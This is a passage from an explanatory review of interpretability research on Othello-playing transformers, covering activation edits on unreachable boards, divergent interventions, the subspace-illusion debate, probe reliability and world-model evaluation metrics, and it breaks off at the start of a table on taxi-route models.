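This suggests that the failures occur because these networks can use an edited board only if some game leads to it. A test with two discs at first seems to support this explanation. In the adjacent game without flips, Brodjian and colleagues recoloured one black and one white disc, which keeps the count at 12 each and makes some of the edited boards reachable. The inverse map scored +0.88 on the reachable boards, with an Edit Fidelity of 0.78. On the unreachable boards it scored +0.65, but its Edit Fidelity was only 0.08, so it damaged the rest of the prediction.

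However, the explanation fails for the boards with a single changed disc. Brodjian and colleagues had fitted the inverse map to positions from every stage of the game. When they refitted it using only positions after 20 moves, the point at which they make the edits, its Edit Index on the single-disc boards rose from −0.03 to +0.86, with a fidelity of 0.75. They used the same network and the same boards, none of which any game could reach.

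The refitted map also worked on edits after 16, 18 and 22 moves, and less well after 24. It failed completely after 17, 19, 21 or 23 moves, when the other player is to move, and made the overall error about five times as large as with no edit.

The original map may have failed because of the disc counts. Without flips or passes, the players have equal numbers of discs on Black's turns, and the player to move has one fewer on White's turns. A map fitted to the whole game could use this difference to infer whose turn it is. Recolouring one disc changes the difference by two, which could make the map write activations for the wrong player's turn. Recolouring one disc of each colour leaves the difference unchanged, and a map fitted only to positions after 20 moves has almost no chance to learn to use it. Brodjian and colleagues did not test this explanation, and it doesn't account for why the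 unreachable two-disc edits did so much damage.

### A game in which every square has one colour

The outflanking game without flips is a different case, because the colour of every disc depends only on its square. The four starting discs form a small checkerboard, with black on D4 and E5 and white on D5 and E4. If the discs so far fit a checkerboard, the next one must fit it too:

- All the squares on a diagonal have the same checkerboard colour, so a diagonal can't contain an opposing disc followed by one of the player's own. No move can outflank along a diagonal.
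- Along a row or column the colours alternate. A move can therefore outflank only one disc, and the player's own disc must be two squares from the new one, on a square of the same checkerboard colour.

So Black fills only black squares and White only white ones. This also gives a simpler way to find the legal moves, the filled-squares rule, which does not depend on the colour of any disc. A player may fill an empty square of their own colour if the next two squares in some direction along its row or column are both filled.

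In this game, the opening move C5 flips nothing, so D5 stays white. This produces the same board that was unreachable in the ordinary game. An edit that turns D5 black would break the checkerboard.

| Board, with White to move | Legal under the outflanking rule | Legal under the filled-squares rule |
|---|---|---|
| After C5, with D5 white | B5, C4, D3, E6, F5 | B5, C4, D3, E6, F5 |
| After the edit, with D5 black | C4, C6, E6 | B5, C4, D3, E6, F5 |

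The two rules agree on every board that a game can reach and disagree only after the edit, so a network could follow either one and have the same loss. A researcher who scores the network against the outflanking rule would count the second answer as a failure, but no game in the training data contains a black disc on D5, so nothing in the data favours the first answer.

The actual tests recoloured discs outside the centre, and the predictions were almost the same as those for the original board. Changing two discs didn't help, since that also breaks the checkerboard. A network that used the filled-squares rule would behave this way, but the result doesn't prove that this network uses it.

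### What a failed edit can mean

The games without flips show that a board can be unreachable even when the training data contain ample evidence about its legal moves. In the adjacent game, squares outside the centre can hold either colour, and legality depends only on which discs touch an empty square. A board with one disc recoloured is new as a whole, but its parts appear in the training data, as they usually do in ordinary Othello. In the outflanking game without flips, the recoloured disc itself never appears in the training data.

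Legal games don't fully determine what the rules would allow on an unreachable board, because a rule with an arbitrary exception for that board would fit the same games. But when the board consists of familiar parts, a network would have to learn an extra exception to give a different answer. In the outflanking game without flips, however, the simpler rule gives the different answer.

A failed edit is therefore much weaker evidence against a world model than a successful edit is for one. The method may have written the wrong activations, as the original inverse map apparently did in the adjacent game without flips. The network may also have had no reason to learn the answer the researcher expects. Before an experiment, researchers can look for a second rule that fits every legal game but gives different moves on the edited board. If they find one, the test can show which rule the network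 learned, but a failed edit wouldn't show that the network ignores the board.

A failure would be more informative if several editing methods all failed on boards made of familiar parts, including some that legal games can reach. Even then, it would be evidence only that the network does not use the description of the board that the researchers chose, and the network might still use some other summary of the game.

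### The smallest summary that still predicts

Computational mechanics, a theory of prediction that grew out of physics, describes the smallest such summary. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, define a process's causal states by grouping together all the histories that have the same probabilities for everything that follows. Two lists of moves, h and h′, belong to the same causal state if

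P(future | h) = P(future | h′)

for every possible future.

Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that the causal state predicts the future as well as the whole history does. It is the smallest summary that does so, and it is unique except on histories with zero probability. "Future" here means the whole future, so two boards that allow the same moves now but would allow different ones later belong to different causal states.

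In randomly played Othello, the board and the player to move determine the probabilities of all later moves, so the causal state never needs to contain more than these. It can contain less because, for example, swapping the colour of every disc and the player to move leaves those probabilities unchanged. A predictor therefore needs only the mine/yours coding that Othello-GPT uses, which records whether each disc belongs to the player to move or to the opponent.

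The rules determine how much of the rest matters:

- **Ordinary Othello:** A disc's colour can affect moves far across the board and many turns later, so the causal state is close to the full board. Some details do drop out near the end, and all finished games are equivalent because nothing follows them.
- **Adjacent, no flips:** A disc's colour stops mattering once all the squares around it are full, because the disc can never change or make another move legal.
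- **Outflanking, no flips:** The filled squares and the player to move are enough. The board adds nothing, since each disc's colour follows from its square.

For the last game, the theory correctly predicts that a network does not need a separate record of colour that an edit could change. Brodjian and colleagues suggest more generally that when the rules are complicated, fewer shortcuts predict as well as the full board, which would explain why a network trained on the ordinary game is the easiest to edit.

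The theory doesn't guarantee success on unreachable boards, however, even in ordinary Othello. Shalizi and Crutchfield note that a predictor can treat histories with zero probability in any way without becoming less accurate. An unreachable board has no legal history, so a perfect predictor of legal games could give any output for one. Othello-GPT usually gives the right moves on these boards because of how the network generalises.

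### Do real networks keep this much?

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) tested whether a network trained to predict the next item keeps only the information it needs for that prediction. They used a simple repeating process that produces two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ. An ideal observer who starts partway through can be in 36 states of knowledge about the process, many of which give the same prediction for the next bit. A small transformer kept these states apart. The distances between its activations closely matched the distances between the states of knowledge (R² = 0.95), but not the distances between next-bit predictions nearly as well (R² = 0.31).

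Shai and colleagues explain that a distinction with no effect on the next item may affect a later one, so a network that discards it will eventually predict worse. They expect the same reasoning to apply to Othello and chess, where the states of knowledge correspond to boards. But the full set of probabilities over boards would need far more dimensions than the residual stream has, so a network would have to compress it. The theory doesn't yet describe how the network would do this.

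In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) found evidence that Othello networks favour a coarser summary of the game than the full board. They gave each board a random label of 0 or 1, retrained the networks on a few labelled examples, and checked how they labelled other positions. A network that relied on the board should give the same label to any two move lists that lead to the same board, and should often give different labels to different boards. On scales where 1 is perfect, the transformer already trained on Othello scored 0.70 on the first measure and 0.62 on the second. A transformer with no earlier training on Othello scored 0.71 and 0.84.

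All the Othello-trained networks were more likely to treat two boards alike if those boards had the same legal moves. In another test, Vafa and colleagues retrained networks to output the board. Even when a network's board was wrong, its legal moves often matched those of the real board.

These results can be consistent with the successful edits, because retraining shows what a network relies on when it learns a new task, while an edit shows what it uses to predict moves. The two methods may also depend on information in different layers. Shai and colleagues found the 36 states only by combining activations from all the layers, because the last layer had lost some of the distinctions between them. If the layers near an Othello network's output similarly keep mainly the legal moves, retraining might build on those and make little use of the board in the middle layers.

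### Why a network may not put the board in one place

Causal states don't explain the failures in the adjacent game without flips. Legal moves in that game depend on which player owns each disc, and every edit in the test changed the legal moves. The network must have had the relevant information, but the theory doesn't specify where or in what form the network stores it.

In the adjacent game without flips, a network could identify a player's discs directly from that player's earlier moves, without first assembling a board at the latest move. One test by Brodjian and colleagues supports this. When they edited the vectors at both the latest move and the move that had placed the recoloured disc, the original inverse map's Edit Index rose to +0.40. Editing only the earlier vector had no effect.

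They also tested the idea in their model that predicts views of two moving discs. In a new version, the viewpoint changed at every step, and the model learned the next viewpoint only after it had summarised what it had seen. It then had to predict the next view from that summary alone. A summary that has to work for any viewpoint should contain more about where the discs really are. With coarse, 8-pixel views, the Edit Index rose from +0.21 to +0.55 for pseudoinverse injection and from −0.07 to +0.42 for gradient steps. When the model could look back at all the earlier views after learning the viewpoint, both methods failed.

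### One network that plays by several sets of rules

The four Othello networks each learned one game, but Chawla and colleagues trained each network on an equal mixture of ordinary Othello and a variant, without labelling which game each list of moves came from. One variant, NoMidFlip, flips only the two outermost discs of an outflanked line, so it differs from ordinary Othello only when a move outflanks three or more discs in a row. Another, DelFlank, starts with the discs spread out, uses adjacent placement and removes outflanked discs from the board.

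The networks shared most of their representation of the board between games. Chawla and colleagues trained a probe on one game and used its directions to edit the board in the other, which worked nearly as well as using the second game's own probe. The edits also worked in DelFlank, so adjacent placement does not by itself prevent editing. However, DelFlank also removes discs, which makes its board hard to read from the moves, so computing the board may help the network more. The comparison with Brodjian and colleagues is only rough, because Chawla and colleagues edited all eight layers.

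The same list of moves can be legal in both ordinary Othello and NoMidFlip but produce different boards. The best prediction then combines the legal moves of both games, weighted by how likely each game is. Chawla and colleagues traced the choice between the games to a small part of the network, in the fourth and fifth layers, that responds mainly to squares whose contents differ between them.

One test used lists of moves that could have come from either ordinary Othello or NoMidFlip, and measured the probability the network gave to next moves legal in only one of the two games. Moves legal only in ordinary Othello received 0.48 of that probability. Pushing one attention head in the fifth layer towards ordinary Othello raised the share to 0.68, and pushing it towards NoMidFlip lowered the share to 0.01. The same kind of push on another head in that layer had no effect. The network therefore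 selects the rules largely separately from the board representation that the two games share.

With DelFlank, the network settles on one game much earlier. Of 20 million random DelFlank games, about 19,500 would still be legal in ordinary Othello after 5 moves, and about 19 after 10. On move lists legal in both games, a probe in the fifth layer read the ordinary board with about 99% accuracy but the DelFlank board with only 67%. Such a list almost certainly comes from ordinary Othello, so keeping an accurate DelFlank board would hardly ever improve the network's predictions.

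Pushing the activations towards DelFlank in the second layer raised the accuracy for the DelFlank board to 77% and made the network predict more DelFlank moves. By the fifth layer, the same kind of push had almost no effect on the predictions. An edit can therefore fail because the network has already selected a different set of rules, even if it would use the edited board under the right rules.

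## Edited activations that no game would produce

A successful edit can also mislead, and an unreachable board makes this harder to rule out. Othello-GPT's activations normally come from a legal list of moves. No legal list leads to an unreachable board, so a network that tracks the board correctly never encodes one without an edit. Because the board has no legal history, the test can exclude memorised sequences as an explanation, but there is also no ordinary run of the network to compare with the edited one.

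If the edited network predicts the right moves, its later layers can compute legal moves from an encoded board. To have a world model, the network must also use the board to predict moves in ordinary games. A sceptic could still doubt that it does, since unusual activations might switch on parts of the network that do nothing in normal play.

The editing method can also make activations unusual, even when the target board is reachable. After an edit at the latest move, the vectors at earlier moves still reflect the original game, and Li and colleagues saw the network restore a disc they had changed. An edit can also overshoot. With pseudoinverse injection, Brodjian and colleagues tried edits up to 100 times as large as the one that makes their probe's output match the target board exactly.

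### How far edits move activations from normal

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, call edited activations "divergent" if they fall outside the range that natural inputs produce. They tested three common editing methods on Llama-based language models:

- Mean-difference patching adds the difference between the average activations for two conditions.
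- A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that describes activations using a small number of active features. The edit replaces the activations with its reconstruction of them.
- Distributed alignment search, or DAS, looks for directions in the activations such that swapping the values along them between two inputs changes the output in the intended way.

Grant and colleagues measured divergence by treating the natural and the edited activations as two clouds of points. They calculated the earth mover's distance between the clouds, which is roughly the least average distance the points in one would have to move to match the other. As a baseline, they calculated the same distance between two sets of natural activations. The distance was greater than the baseline for all three methods. Grant and colleagues note that this doesn't make the methods invalid or their conclusions wrong.

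They also prove that swapping individual coordinates nearly always causes some divergence. Suppose the natural activations of some kind fill a circle of radius r centred on the origin, with one at (r, 0) and another at (0, r). Taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives (r, r), which is about 1.41r from the origin and so outside the circle. Swaps are certain to stay inside a set only if the set contains every combination of its coordinates' values.

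The same theorem applies to boards if each of the 64 squares is a coordinate. Because the rules link the squares to one another, a researcher can combine square states that each occur in real games into a board that no game can reach. A better editing method could reduce other kinds of divergence, but it couldn't remove the kind that comes from an unreachable target without changing the target board.

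### A correct answer by an abnormal route

Grant and colleagues constructed a small network to show how divergence can mislead. It takes four numbers, h₁ to h₄, and computes three units:

u₁ = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

u₂ = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)

u₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network outputs A if the three units add up to more than zero, and B otherwise. Each output has two natural inputs. The average A input minus the average B input is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adding this difference to a B input should turn it into an A input.

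| Input | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Natural A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) after the edit: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| (0, 0, 1, 1) after the edit: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

The edit switches the network's answer to A in both cases. But for the input (0, 0, 1, 0), it works only through u₃, which is zero for every natural input. Grant and colleagues call this a hidden pathway. A researcher who looked only at the answers would count both edits as evidence of how the network normally recognises an A.

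When Grant and colleagues moved the edited input back to the nearest mixture of natural A inputs, the network no longer answered A. This supports their diagnosis, although the mixture isn't a natural input either. It lies halfway between the two natural A inputs, where all three units are zero.

An edit can work in one context and fail in another. Grant and colleagues added a third answer, C, which depends partly on a separate context number. With the edited input that relies on u₃, the network answers A if the context number is below 0.75 and C if it is above. With natural inputs, it never answers C when the context number is below 1. An edit tested only with context numbers below 0.75 would therefore look safe. Brodjian and colleagues made nearly all their Othello edits after exactly 20 moves, so their scores are weak evidence of whether the same edits would fail later in a game. The older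 test by Nanda and colleagues, after move 30, provides some evidence about later positions.

### When divergence is harmless

Not all divergence matters. Let ψ be everything the network does after the edit. A change v to the activations has no effect on the output if

ψ(x + v) = ψ(x)

for every relevant activation x. Grant and colleagues generally regard such changes as harmless. For example, if later layers use only the sign of some number, an edit may give it an unusual size without affecting the output. Even then, the change could mislead someone who was studying the steps inside ψ. Whether a divergence is harmful therefore depends on the claim that the edit is meant to support.

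An edit to an unreachable board can't be entirely harmless in this sense. It is meant to produce the legal moves for a board that no natural activations encode, so at least part of the divergence has to affect the output. The predicted moves can still support the claim that later layers can apply the legality rule to new combinations of discs, but they can't establish on their own that those layers use the same units and connections in ordinary games.

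Grant and colleagues' proposed remedy is to train the edit to stay close to natural activations. For each edit, they average natural activations that already have the values the edit is supposed to produce. They then penalise the edit for its distance from that average:

total loss = ε × (distance from the natural average) + (error in the edited network's behaviour).

The weight ε controls how much the distance matters. A small ε reduced divergence in a 7-billion-parameter language model without reducing accuracy. In a simpler artificial task, training on the distance alone reduced the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99%. The resulting edits also worked better on examples that differed from those used to find them. However, Grant and colleagues warn that a smaller divergence can still activate a hidden pathway, and they have no general way to identify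 the harmful cases.

An unreachable Othello board has no natural activations to average, so this remedy can't be applied to it directly. A version that treats each square separately might still help. Real games provide plenty of activations from positions where D5 holds a disc of the player to move, and plenty from positions where C5 holds an opponent's disc, even if no game combines them in the required way. A researcher could keep the edit for each square close to natural values, but the combination would still be unnatural.

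### The subspace illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) described a similar problem two years earlier in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* They studied edits that replace the activations' value along one direction with the value from another input. Such an edit can change the output as intended even when the network doesn't normally use that direction.

Their simplest example is a network that copies its input, x. It first computes three hidden numbers,

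(h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x),

and then the output

y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃.

The input x normally reaches the output through h₃. The network also stores x in h₁, but h₁ is disconnected because it does not affect the output. The value h₂ could affect the output, but it is dormant because it is always zero.

Suppose the input is 1 and a researcher wants the network to act as if it were 5. Swapping h₃ would do this in the normal way. The researcher could instead swap the value along the direction that combines h₁ and h₂ equally. This changes the hidden numbers from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, which is the right answer even though h₃ still contains the old input. The edit works because it uses the information about the input in h₁, which is disconnected from the output, to change h₂, which is normally dormant but can affect the output.

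Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, a language model. They gave it sentences that name two people, such as Mary and John, and break off just before saying whom John gave something to. GPT-2 normally completes this example with "Mary", using information about which name came first. The researchers used DAS to look for a direction that carries this information in the residual stream. They also looked for one inside an MLP, the part of a transformer layer that processes each token's vector separately. This MLP expands the vector to 3,072 numbers and then compresses the result to 768, so at least three quarters of the possible directions inside it have no effect on its output.

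The table shows what percentage of the model's preference for the right name each swap removed. At 100%, the model has no preference on average, and above 100% it prefers the wrong name.

| What was swapped | Inside the MLP | In the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All the activations at that point | −8% | 123.6% |

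Inside the MLP, most of the effect depended on the disconnected part, and swapping all the activations made the model slightly more confident in the right name. In the residual stream, all three swaps had similar effects. Makelov and colleagues conclude that the direction in the residual stream is faithful to how the model normally works, but not the one in the MLP. They also found an effective direction inside the MLP after replacing its weights with random numbers, which suggests that such directions don't depend on anything the MLP has learned.

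### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They show that the test Makelov and colleagues used would also reject h₃, the normal route in the copying network. The direction of h₃ is (0, 0, 1), which splits into two parts:

(0, 0, 1) = (0, −0.4, 0.8) + (0, 0.4, 0.2).

The output weights cancel the (0, −0.4, 0.8) part, so it counts as disconnected. Without it, swapping an input of 5 into a run with an input of 1 gives an output of only 1.8. The swap loses four fifths of its effect, even though h₃ is the route the network uses. This happens because natural activations also vary in directions that later layers ignore. Wu and colleagues see no reason to require that activations vary only in directions that later layers use, and they regard the supposed illusions as facts about how networks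 distribute information.

They also think the evidence from GPT-2 is weak. The direction in the MLP changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything relevant. They point out that the measure in the table can be large even when the model's behaviour doesn't change. For example, an edit that lowered the probability of the right name from 50.5% to 50.25% would remove about half the preference without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues had argued that such partial effects matter because several parts of a model often contribute to one decision. Edits to three parts that each removed half the preference would together reliably change the answer.

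Both groups found the information about name order mainly in the residual stream, so they disagree less about the data than about what counts as an explanation. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction in their copying network is artificial, since rotating the axes makes the "illusory" direction the normal route. Their argument for real models assumes that MLPs and attention heads are meaningful units. Whichever view is right, the copying network shows that we can't tell from a correct output alone how the information reached it.

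The Othello edits avoid the conditions that make this problem most likely. They act on the residual stream, as Makelov and colleagues recommend, because everything the network computes at a given place in the list has to pass through it. They also use directions from probes trained only to read discs, whereas DAS chooses directions for their effect on the output and so can find a dormant one that happens to help. A probe's direction could still overlap with a dormant one, but the probe's training doesn't reward this.

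However, these safeguards don't rule out Grant and colleagues' hidden pathway. In their example, the edit changes a layer's input, much as an edit to the residual stream does, and the dormant unit is inside that layer. The mean-difference edit also wasn't chosen for its effect on the answer.

### Whether an edit changes the right thing

An edit may also give the right result for the wrong reason if it changes more than its target. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, propose two measures. Completeness is how fully an edit changes the property it targets, and selectivity is how little it changes other properties. They combine the two in a reliability score:

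reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity).

An edit that does nothing is perfectly selective but has a completeness of 0, so its reliability is 0. An edit with a completeness of 1 and a selectivity of 0.5 has a reliability of 0.67.

To measure these properties, Canby and colleagues used separate "validation" probes, trained on different data from the probes that guide the edits. They did this because an edit might change the output of the probe that guided it without changing what the model represents. They tested six methods on BERT, a language model that fills in missing words. In a sentence like "the boy with the keys ___ the door", the edit should change whether BERT represents the subject, "boy", as singular or plural, without changing how it represents "keys".

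Every method traded completeness against selectivity, and none was reliable in all layers. Edits that replaced a property with a different value were far more reliable than edits that tried to erase it. The more reliable edits also had larger effects on BERT's behaviour, which is some evidence that these effects don't come mainly from unintended changes to other properties. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applies the same scores to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a much smaller model. Its new method had perfect completeness and was usually the most reliable, but on one grammar task an older method disturbed other properties less.

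For Othello, an edit would be complete if an independent probe read the new disc on the edited square, and selective if the probe's readings of the other 63 squares stayed the same. The main Othello experiments don't report these scores. Baldwin's edit to A1 had poor selectivity because it also recoloured B2. Brodjian and colleagues found that even a perfect reading from the probe that guides the edit can be misleading. In their model, which predicts views of two moving discs, pseudoinverse injection made that probe's output match the new positions exactly, but the predicted view hardly changed.

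### Controls for board edits

Researchers have several ways to check whether an edited board works for the wrong reasons, and they have used only some of them in Othello.

| Control | What it helps to rule out | Used in Othello? |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the correct legal moves in advance | Accidental changes that look like success | Yes |
| Compare different editing methods | Quirks of one method | Yes |
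| Compare matched reachable boards | Effects specific to unreachable boards | Yes |
| Make random changes of the same size | Effects of any large disturbance | Not in the main experiments; used in chess |
| Swap in activations from real games | Effects of unnatural activations | Not by Brodjian and colleagues, who used it in their moving-disc model |

Legal moves are a much more demanding test than the examples of dormant pathways, where an edit only has to change one number or choose between two answers. An Othello edit in the original benchmark changes the legality of about two squares on average, and the network has to change its predictions for those squares and no others. A disturbance that changed two of the 60 squares at random would pick the right pair once in 1,770 tries. Random changes aren't a realistic model of a dormant pathway, which could be related to the edited square, but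 to explain the results, such a pathway would have to follow the outflanking rule on nearly all of 1,000 boards. Training adjusts the network only on natural activations, so it is hard to see why it would build a pathway that predicts legal moves accurately but is never used in ordinary games.

Brodjian and colleagues compared three methods that change the activations in very different ways. The edited activations therefore probably differ from those of real games in quite different ways, yet all three methods gave similar scores. The methods aren't fully independent, because they all describe the board in the same mine/yours terms and were fitted to activations from the same network. The same methods failed in the outflanking game without flips, so they don't force a network to produce the moves a researcher wants.

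The nearly equal scores on matched reachable and unreachable boards suggest that the lack of a legal history causes little additional error. They don't show that the model processes either kind of edited activation as it would one from a real game, since the editing method could cause the same deviation in both.

A random edit of the same size would show whether the network's response depends on the direction of the change. Davis and colleagues found that it does in chess. The same result in Othello would be useful, but it wouldn't settle the dispute about dormant pathways, because the illusory direction in the copying network isn't random and would easily pass this control.

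### Swapping in activations from real games

The most direct check on a reachable board is to find a legal game that ends on the target board, run the network on it, and copy the resulting vector into the run for the original game. Each vector is then one that a legal game produced, although the combination of the copied vector with the original game's earlier vectors is still unnatural.

Brodjian and colleagues did this with their moving-disc model. Every edited arrangement in that world is possible, so they could generate a full history for it and copy the model's activations.

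| Residual point | Edit Index, copied activations | Edit Index, inverse map |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.09 | −0.23 |
| 1 | +0.41 | +0.06 |
| 3 | +0.77 | +0.44 |
| 5 | +0.89 | +0.57 |
| 8 | +0.91 | +0.55 |

Both kinds of edit improve through the early layers and then level off, which is some evidence that the inverse map produces something close to what the model normally uses. The copied activations work better throughout, so much of the inverse map's remaining error comes from the map itself rather than from the later layers being unable to use the new arrangement.

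Copying a whole vector does not test for a world model, because the vector contains everything the network has computed so far, including any predictions it has begun to form. Copying it at the last point in the network replaces the network's answer. The copied activations are still useful as a standard for judging the edited ones.

In Othello, this standard can be applied to reachable boards. The search by Brodjian and colleagues found a legal game for each of 441 edited boards, so a researcher could run the network on those games and compare the results with those from the edits. The comparison should cover both the predicted moves and which units become active in the later layers, because a hidden pathway can produce the right moves.

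Individual lines from an unreachable board still occur in real games. In the C5 example, the line that lets White play D3 on the edited board also occurs after the ordinary opening E3. If the same units respond to that line in both cases, the edited network is probably finding the move the way it normally does. If different units respond, the correct prediction would be much weaker evidence about how the network plays ordinary games.

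## Illegal moves and partial rules in models that pass

A network that passes the test on unreachable boards computes legal moves from an encoded board, but the edits don't show whether it uses one general outflanking rule or hundreds of small rules about particular lines. Looking at which units respond to a line of discs can help answer this. A network can also pass and still make illegal moves in ordinary games, because there it has to work out the board from the moves first, whereas an edit gives it a finished board.

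### Hundreds of neurons, each with its own lines

In 2024, a group of researchers studied Othello-GPT's neurons, the individual units inside its MLPs, to find out how the network works out the board from the moves, and the legal moves from the board. Their best guess was that it does both with many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board. They could not rule out that it also has a single compact procedure.

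To study the step from board to moves, they looked for neurons that detect the lines of discs that make a move legal. They treated each neuron as a yes-or-no detector and calculated its F1 score, which is close to 1 only if the neuron is nearly always active when one of its lines is on the board and nearly always inactive when none is. On 60,000 boards, 610 neurons scored above 0.99.

Neurons in the fifth to seventh layers covered 75.2% of the possible lines at that standard, counting only neurons whose lines all make the same square playable. With a threshold of 0.9 and no such restriction, they covered 90.6%. The real coverage is probably higher, because the researchers counted 1,036 lines across all 64 squares, including 76 that start on the four central squares, where nobody can ever play. Out of the remaining 960 lines, the shares would be about 81% and 98%.

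The researchers then switched these neurons off. In the fourth to seventh layers, this lowered the probability of the neuron's square by 1.5% on average and barely affected other squares, so each neuron slightly raises the probability of one move. In the last layer, switching a neuron off raised the probability of its square by 15% on average. The researchers think the last-layer neurons even out the predictions, since all legal moves are equally likely in random games. Without them, a square that is legal along three lines might have its probability raised three times, making it too high.

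The rules for working out the board are rougher. One rule, in the first two layers, in effect assigns B4, C4 and D4 to the player who just played A4 if B4 and C4 are both filled. These squares run straight down from A4, so the rule is right when the move flipped B4 and C4 by trapping them between A4 and D4. But A4 may have been legal because of discs along its row, with nothing flipped in its column. The rule then gives the wrong owner for B4 or C4, and the network takes more layers to reach the right answer using other rules.

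Some neurons respond mainly to the number of moves played. Corners and edge squares are rarely playable early in a game and often playable later, so the move number alone helps predict which squares are playable. The model uses this simple sequence statistic alongside the board, and editing the board doesn't change it.

This doesn't make the network's method a poor one. A game can have 60 moves and the network has only eight layers, so it can't update the board one move at a time and has to do many checks in parallel. An ordinary Othello program also checks every square in every direction, and if it ran all its checks at once, they too would look like many unrelated local tests. For the edits, it matters whether the set of line rules is complete, and evidence from the neurons suggests that it nearly is.

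The rules that compute the board are a more likely source of mistakes, since each is unreliable on its own and depends on other rules to correct it. The researchers suggest that the network's rare illegal moves come from unusual positions that its rules handle badly. If the fault lies in how the network computes the board, an edit can't reveal it.

### Late positions, where the moves can come first

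The network may also rely on different rules at different stages of the game. In the second half, it often computes the legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. Because a player can often find the legal moves without knowing the whole board, Nanda and colleagues also tried looser tests than getting every square right. The moves still often came first when they required only 90% of the squares, or only the squares that make each legal move playable.

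Their probes also became less accurate towards the end of the game, and in a growing share of positions they could not read the whole board correctly from any layer. Nanda and colleagues could not tell whether the network tracks the board less accurately because simpler clues are enough by then, or uses simpler clues because it can't keep track of the board.

Edits still work at this stage, leaving about 6 wrong moves per 100 boards instead of 99. Nanda and colleagues suggest this may be because the network has several separate mechanisms for finding legal moves, or because its early layers make a rough prediction from simple clues that later layers refine using the board.

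The simple clues may also depend on the discs. For example, an empty square whose neighbours all belong to the player to move is always illegal, because it has no opposing disc next to it to outflank. An edit that recolours one of those neighbours changes both the board and the clue. The late edits are therefore good evidence that the network still uses the discs, but weaker evidence about which rules it applies to them.

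In the first few moves, the board and the legal moves were sometimes both correct after the first layer. Nanda and colleagues suspect the model memorised these openings, since there are few possible ones.

### Different histories, same board

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compares different move lists that lead to the same board, whereas a board edit keeps the move list and changes the board. For example, from Othello-GPT's mirrored starting position (black discs on D4 and E5, white discs on D5 and E4), the openings C5-C6-D6 and D6-C6-C5 lead to the same board. The same continuations are legal after both openings, so a network that computes the board from the moves should treat the two openings alike.

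Their method comes from the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result about formal languages. The theorem implies that if two states of a system are really different, some sequence of moves is legal from one and illegal from the other. This gives two kinds of score:

- **Compression** uses two lists that lead to the same state. The researchers generate 30 continuations from the model after the first list, keeping only moves with a probability above 1%. The pair fails if any of those moves has a probability below 1% after the second list.
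- **Distinction** uses two lists that lead to different states. Recall is the share of the real differences between their legal continuations that the model reproduces. Precision is the share of the differences in the model's continuations that are real.

The continuations have to be longer than one move because a program can nearly always make a legal next move without tracking the board. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect Four that has seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which the players drop discs until the board is full. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move more than 99% of the time, since columns rarely fill up before the end, but its distinction recall is zero.

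They applied the scores to the two Othello networks that Li and colleagues had trained. They also added detours, replacing some of each network's moves with other random legal moves, and checked whether the game stayed legal to the end.

| Othello network | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Fully legal games, no detours | Fully legal games, 1% detours | Fully legal games, 10% detours |
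|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 100% | 66% | 5% |
| Random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 100% | 99% | 97% |

The network trained on championship games plays legally as long as it chooses all the moves itself, but a single unexpected move, or detour, often makes it fail. At a detour rate of 1%, about 55% of 60-move games would have no detour. If all of those games stayed legal, only about a quarter of the games with a detour stayed legal.

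Its compression score of zero probably exaggerates the problem. In random games, the probabilities of the next moves depend only on the board and the player to move, but in games between people they also depend on who is playing, and the order of moves gives some information about that. A network could track the board perfectly and still give a weak move a probability of 2% after one list of moves and 0.5% after another that leads to the same position. The detour test doesn't have this weakness, because the researchers scored those games against the rules.

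The network trained on random games does well on every measure, and both Li and colleagues and Nanda and colleagues edited it successfully. Karvonen notes that the same techniques gave poor results on an Othello network trained on human games. So for these two networks, the edits and the comparison of histories give consistent results.

Even the better network isn't sound, because it sometimes predicts an illegal move after a legal list of moves. Depending on the kind and frequency of detours, 1% to 4% of its games contained an illegal move. At its error rate on ordinary test games, 0.01% per move, only about 0.6% of 60-move games would contain one. Unusual positions may therefore be harder for it, though the samples are too small to be sure.

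### A taxi model with an apparently incoherent map

The best-known result from the same paper concerns taxi rides. Vafa and colleagues represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets and trained transformers on rides. Each ride consisted of an origin, a destination, a list of compass directions such as N or SW, and an end marker. They trained one model on shortest routes, another on shortest routes under varied traffic, and a third on random walks.

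| Training rides | Legal top predictions | Current intersection read by a probe | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
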